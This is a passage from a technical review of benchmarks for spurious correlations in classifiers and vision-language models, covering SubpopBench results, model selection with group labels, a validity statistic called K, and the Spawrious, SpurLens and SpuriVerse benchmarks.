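Subsampling groups does well with little data. It keeps 56 images from each of the four groups on Waterbirds, or 224 of the 4,795 training images, and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. A pass through the data took about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Pretraining must help, since 224 photographs could hardly teach a network to recognise birds from scratch. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the extra data.

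Their paper describes MultiNLI inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that all four datasets have a large class imbalance, but later they write that three of the four do, and in their counts each label has a third of the MultiNLI pairs. These counts match those that LaBonte and colleagues list, so MultiNLI is balanced by class and unbalanced only by group.

MultiNLI's classes are almost balanced, so subsampling them discards only 309 of 206,175 pairs and is almost identical to ERM. It still scored 2.7 points lower than ERM. Chance and tuning must explain nearly all of that gap, so other differences of two or three points in the table deserve little weight.

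### Group labels for choosing a model

ERM scores 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA in this comparison, up from 60.0% and 41.1% in the standard setting of Sagawa and colleagues. For this comparison, the researchers chose the training settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even their ERM models benefited from group labels. This probably explains much of the improvement.

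When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, the methods lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets. Group DRO dropped to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached when models were selected with validation group labels, even though group DRO still had group labels for the whole training set. On these datasets, group labels helped worst-group accuracy more in the validation set than in the training set.

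Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with their library, SubpopBench, which covers 20 methods and 12 datasets. When group labels are unavailable, they recommend choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *class*. They compared several such rules for deciding when to stop training against an oracle that always picks the best worst-group accuracy. The table gives the points lost relative to the oracle. CheXpert is the collection of chest X-rays mentioned earlier, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

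| Rule for choosing | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

The rule probably works because small groups often belong to rare classes. A model that does poorly on blond people in general also does poorly on blond men. But blond men make up only 6% of the blond photographs in CelebA's validation set, so a model that classified every blond woman and half the blond men correctly would still have 97% accuracy on the class. The rule should be less useful on MultiNLI, which has no rare class and was not among the six datasets.

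Group labels in training still matter a great deal to methods designed around them. If nobody supplies any, group DRO in SubpopBench treats each class as a group. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* reports results for the same method, under the same procedure, with all group labels available:

| Group DRO, worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
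|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 68.3% | 73.1% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Group labels in training and validation | 87.2% | 84.8% | 75.6% | 72.5% |

The labels are worth between 11 and 19 points. A ranking of methods therefore holds only for the labels that the researchers made available.

### Disagreement between rankings

If the benchmarks measured the same ability, a method that did well on one should do well on the others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* used the published SubpopBench scores to calculate how strongly the methods' scores on each dataset correlated with their scores on every other. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

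Methods ranked very differently on Waterbirds and NICO++, which contains 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. DFR, the last-layer method, was the best on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Saturation does not explain the reversal, because the scores on both datasets had a standard deviation of about 6 points.

The reversal is less solid than it looks. When Yang and colleagues withheld all group labels, DFR scored highest on both datasets, at 89.0% and 38.0%. Scores on NICO++ also seem to depend on very few images, since some methods got exactly 33.3% or exactly 25.0% in all three runs. At least one NICO++ group has no training images, so the dataset partly tests whether a model can handle unseen combinations rather than whether it can resist a misleading cue.

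### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

The same paper proposes three requirements for a benchmark and a way to check each:

- **ERM fails.** An ordinary model should do much worse on some groups than on others. The check is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Methods get different scores.** The check is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Similar benchmarks agree.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones. The paper calls this *convergent validity*.

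To check agreement, the researchers wanted a measure of similarity that reflects how strongly the attribute and the label are associated, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. Mutual information, a common measure of association, reflects only the first. It would be just as high if noise completely hid the backgrounds in Waterbirds, even though no network could then use them.

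They therefore train the same network twice, once by ERM and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. The statistic K compares how well the two models predict the labels of the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},\,M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},\,M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}$$

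Here X and Y are the inputs and labels of the worst group, M_RW is the reweighted model and M_ERM is the ordinary one. A high K means the reweighted model assigns much higher probability to the correct labels than the ordinary one does, so the correlation was making the task harder. A K near zero means reweighting made little difference.

Colored MNIST allows a rough calculation by hand, assuming natural logarithms and an average over images. Take a group in which colour conflicts with the label. The best predictor for the pooled training data gives the correct label a probability of 0.346 when the shape matches the label and 0.056 when it does not. The best predictor for equally weighted groups ignores colour and gives 0.75 or 0.25. The shape matches the label for three images in four, so

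$$K=(0.75\ln 0.75+0.25\ln 0.25)-(0.75\ln 0.346+0.25\ln 0.056)\approx 0.95$$

The reported value of 0.80 is reasonably close to the calculated one. The calculation also shows that K is not higher, despite such a tempting cue, because the random label flips prevent even a model that ignores colour from being confident and right.

K rose when the researchers strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA and when they added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Its values were almost the same when they replaced the reweighted model with one trained by group DRO (the two sets correlated at 0.97) or changed the learning rate or batch size. Randomly altering the attribute labels made K less sensitive to the spurious correlation.

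### Which benchmarks pass

To check convergent validity, the researchers plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K. If a benchmark is valid, agreement should fall as the difference grows. The last column of the table shows how steeply it falls, so a higher number is better. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
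|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a set of nine broad ImageNet classes meant to test whether models rely on backgrounds, fails all three checks. MultiNLI fails only the convergent validity check. The researchers did not test Adult-Confounded or Camelyon17.

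They made Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants as controls. Citybirds has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but with streets and farmland behind the birds instead of water and forest. A sound procedure should give similar results on both, and K and convergent validity are the same. LISA, which trains on blends of selected examples, is best on Waterbirds and reweighting is best on Citybirds, but the gaps are small. LISA comes within 2 points of the top score on Citybirds, and reweighting comes within 0.3 points on Waterbirds.

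Animals vs. Plants also copies the group sizes of Waterbirds, with continent (Asia or Europe) as the attribute. A simple classifier could not tell the continents apart, so the attribute offers no practical shortcut. The researchers still count the dataset as passing the first two checks, so those checks alone cannot establish that a benchmark tests spurious correlations.

### What K may be measuring

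K does not simply follow the strength of the correlation. Yang and colleagues measure that strength by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the attribute A and the label Y are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other:

$$\text{norm}I(A;Y)=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

I is the mutual information and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. For the training groups, the formula gives 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments (using the single attribute for any identity). CelebA nevertheless has a higher K than Waterbirds, and CivilComments has a K of 1.00 even though its value from the formula is the lowest of the four.

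Rare labels could explain this, because reweighting also corrects for them, as noted for CelebA. CelebA and CivilComments both have a rare class and a high K, while MultiNLI, whose link is similarly weak, has no rare class and a K near zero. Animals vs. Plants is evidence against this explanation, because it has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds but a K of only 0.22. However, its task is easy, with a best worst-group accuracy of 91.75%, and a rare class hurts accuracy less when a model is rarely uncertain.

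The convergent validity score also adds little to the case against MultiNLI. The researchers acknowledge that K depends on the model and that values from ResNet-50, which they used for images, are not comparable with values from BERT, which they used for text. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the study, so the slope for MultiNLI must rest largely on comparisons with image datasets. MultiNLI may well still be a poor benchmark for this purpose, given how few pairs contain the cue.

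### Choosing a method for a new dataset

The paper recommends calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the nearest K. It tests this on eight datasets, including Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. It compares this approach with using resampling, the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks.

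The nearest-benchmark rule did better on five of the eight datasets, equally well on one and worse on two. Its average over all eight was about half a point worse because it lost 7.7 points on MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. It gained 0.4 points on Dollar Street. Simply balancing the groups would have done about as well, which fits the results of Idrissi and colleagues. Reweighting, resampling, group DRO and a method that retrains the final classifier were also the most consistent across benchmarks.

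The researchers acknowledge that all their checks require group labels and that the standard deviations are sensitive to outliers. They also acknowledge that a benchmark could satisfy a requirement in principle but fail the check they used, and that a small spread across methods could mean that every method is weak. They add that MultiNLI's makers never intended it as a test of spurious correlations, so the criticism applies to those who adopted it for that purpose. Their objection to CelebA is ethical and does not depend on these results.

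### Tests on new environments

Benchmarks that test a model in a new environment, such as Camelyon17, have prompted a separate criticism. On many of them, ERM gets the highest accuracy, and models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. This pattern is surprising if models rely on spurious features, because relying on them more should help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere.

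*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that the pattern arises because the test sets do not contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations they are supposed to test. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes the pattern to averaging instead. Its method searches a test set for coherent subsets in which the pattern does not hold, and it found such subsets in widely used benchmarks.

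ERM also had the highest average at the Camelyon17 test hospital, though not by a clear margin. A single average for the whole hospital cannot show, for example, whether errors are concentrated in patches with a particular kind of staining.

### Pretraining and harder image benchmarks

Most baseline results for these datasets come from networks pretrained on ImageNet or on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues found that larger pretraining collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, an extended version of ImageNet, did better than those pretrained on the standard version, and networks pretrained on the still larger SWAG collection did better again. Text models showed no clear trend across architectures, and BERT was already competitive with the alternatives. As on Camelyon17, a fair comparison of methods therefore requires the same pretraining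 for each method.

A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing methods as scores rise. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues cite this saturation as one reason for building *Spawrious*, a set of image benchmarks first released in 2023. They used an image generator to produce about 152,000 realistic pictures and a captioning model to remove unsuitable ones. The pictures form six benchmarks, with three levels of difficulty for each of two kinds of correlation.

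In a *one-to-one* correlation, as in Waterbirds, each class has its own typical background. In a *many-to-many* correlation, a set of classes shares a set of backgrounds. For example, foxes and wolves might appear in snow or forest during training, while camels and goats appear in desert or on rocks, with the two sets of backgrounds swapped in the test. The background only narrows the answer to two animals, so a model has to learn something about the animals themselves, but it can still fail badly when the backgrounds are swapped. Lynch and colleagues report that leading methods for group robustness struggle with their benchmarks.

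### Vision-language models on the old benchmarks

A *vision-language model* answers questions about images and can attempt the Waterbirds task from an instruction alone. If it has never trained on the dataset, the planted correlation cannot mislead it, so any reliance on the background must come from its earlier training. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) argues that Waterbirds and CelebA do not challenge these models for that reason. Both datasets were made for classifiers that learn from the biased images.

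The models still rely on context in other pictures. Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-4 which items often appear near a given object, then used an object detector to find photographs with and without each item. They asked several models whether the object was there and kept the item that most affected their answers. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the item was present and 67.6% when it was not. It was also 26 times as likely to report an absent object when the item was present as when it was not.

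Keeping the largest of many differences exaggerates the typical effect, although the gaps were larger than a random baseline would produce. The photographs without the companion may also be harder in other ways. Even so, the drop is large enough that the models very likely rely on context to some extent. Naming the misleading cue in the prompt did not help much.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested whether several vision-language models reveal such a cue when they explain their answers. They measured each bias as the difference in accuracy between questions where a cue favoured the right answer and those where it favoured the wrong one. They then used GPT-4.1 to sort the explanations by whether they relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out.

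Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step mentioned their biases far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even these models mentioned cues in an image less often than hints in the text. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that their experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds support these findings. They suspect that models mention a cue more often when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, a model should cite a lake as evidence of a waterbird more often than it cites a person's gender as evidence of hair colour. An explanation that leaves out gender is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

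### SpuriVerse

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark for vision-language models from model errors instead of a cue chosen in advance. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images incorrectly. It then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed on 194.

For each of those, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, an umbrella on a sunny day might lead a model to answer that it is raining. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. For each case, the benchmark includes the original question and the ten generated images that contain the cue.

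| Model | Original questions | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions. That result is less striking because the researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes. The generated images are better evidence, although the researchers also selected those cases for large drops in accuracy. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

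SpuriVerse covers far more cues than the older benchmarks, which makes it possible to test whether a model can learn to resist cues it has not met before. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of the 124 cases and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, original questions | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
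|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images with cues and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and looking at the whole scene. The models may also have learned a cruder habit of avoiding the most obvious answer, since that answer is wrong in every fine-tuning example with a cue. That habit would carry over to new cues and cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen, and adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data recovered only about half of the loss.
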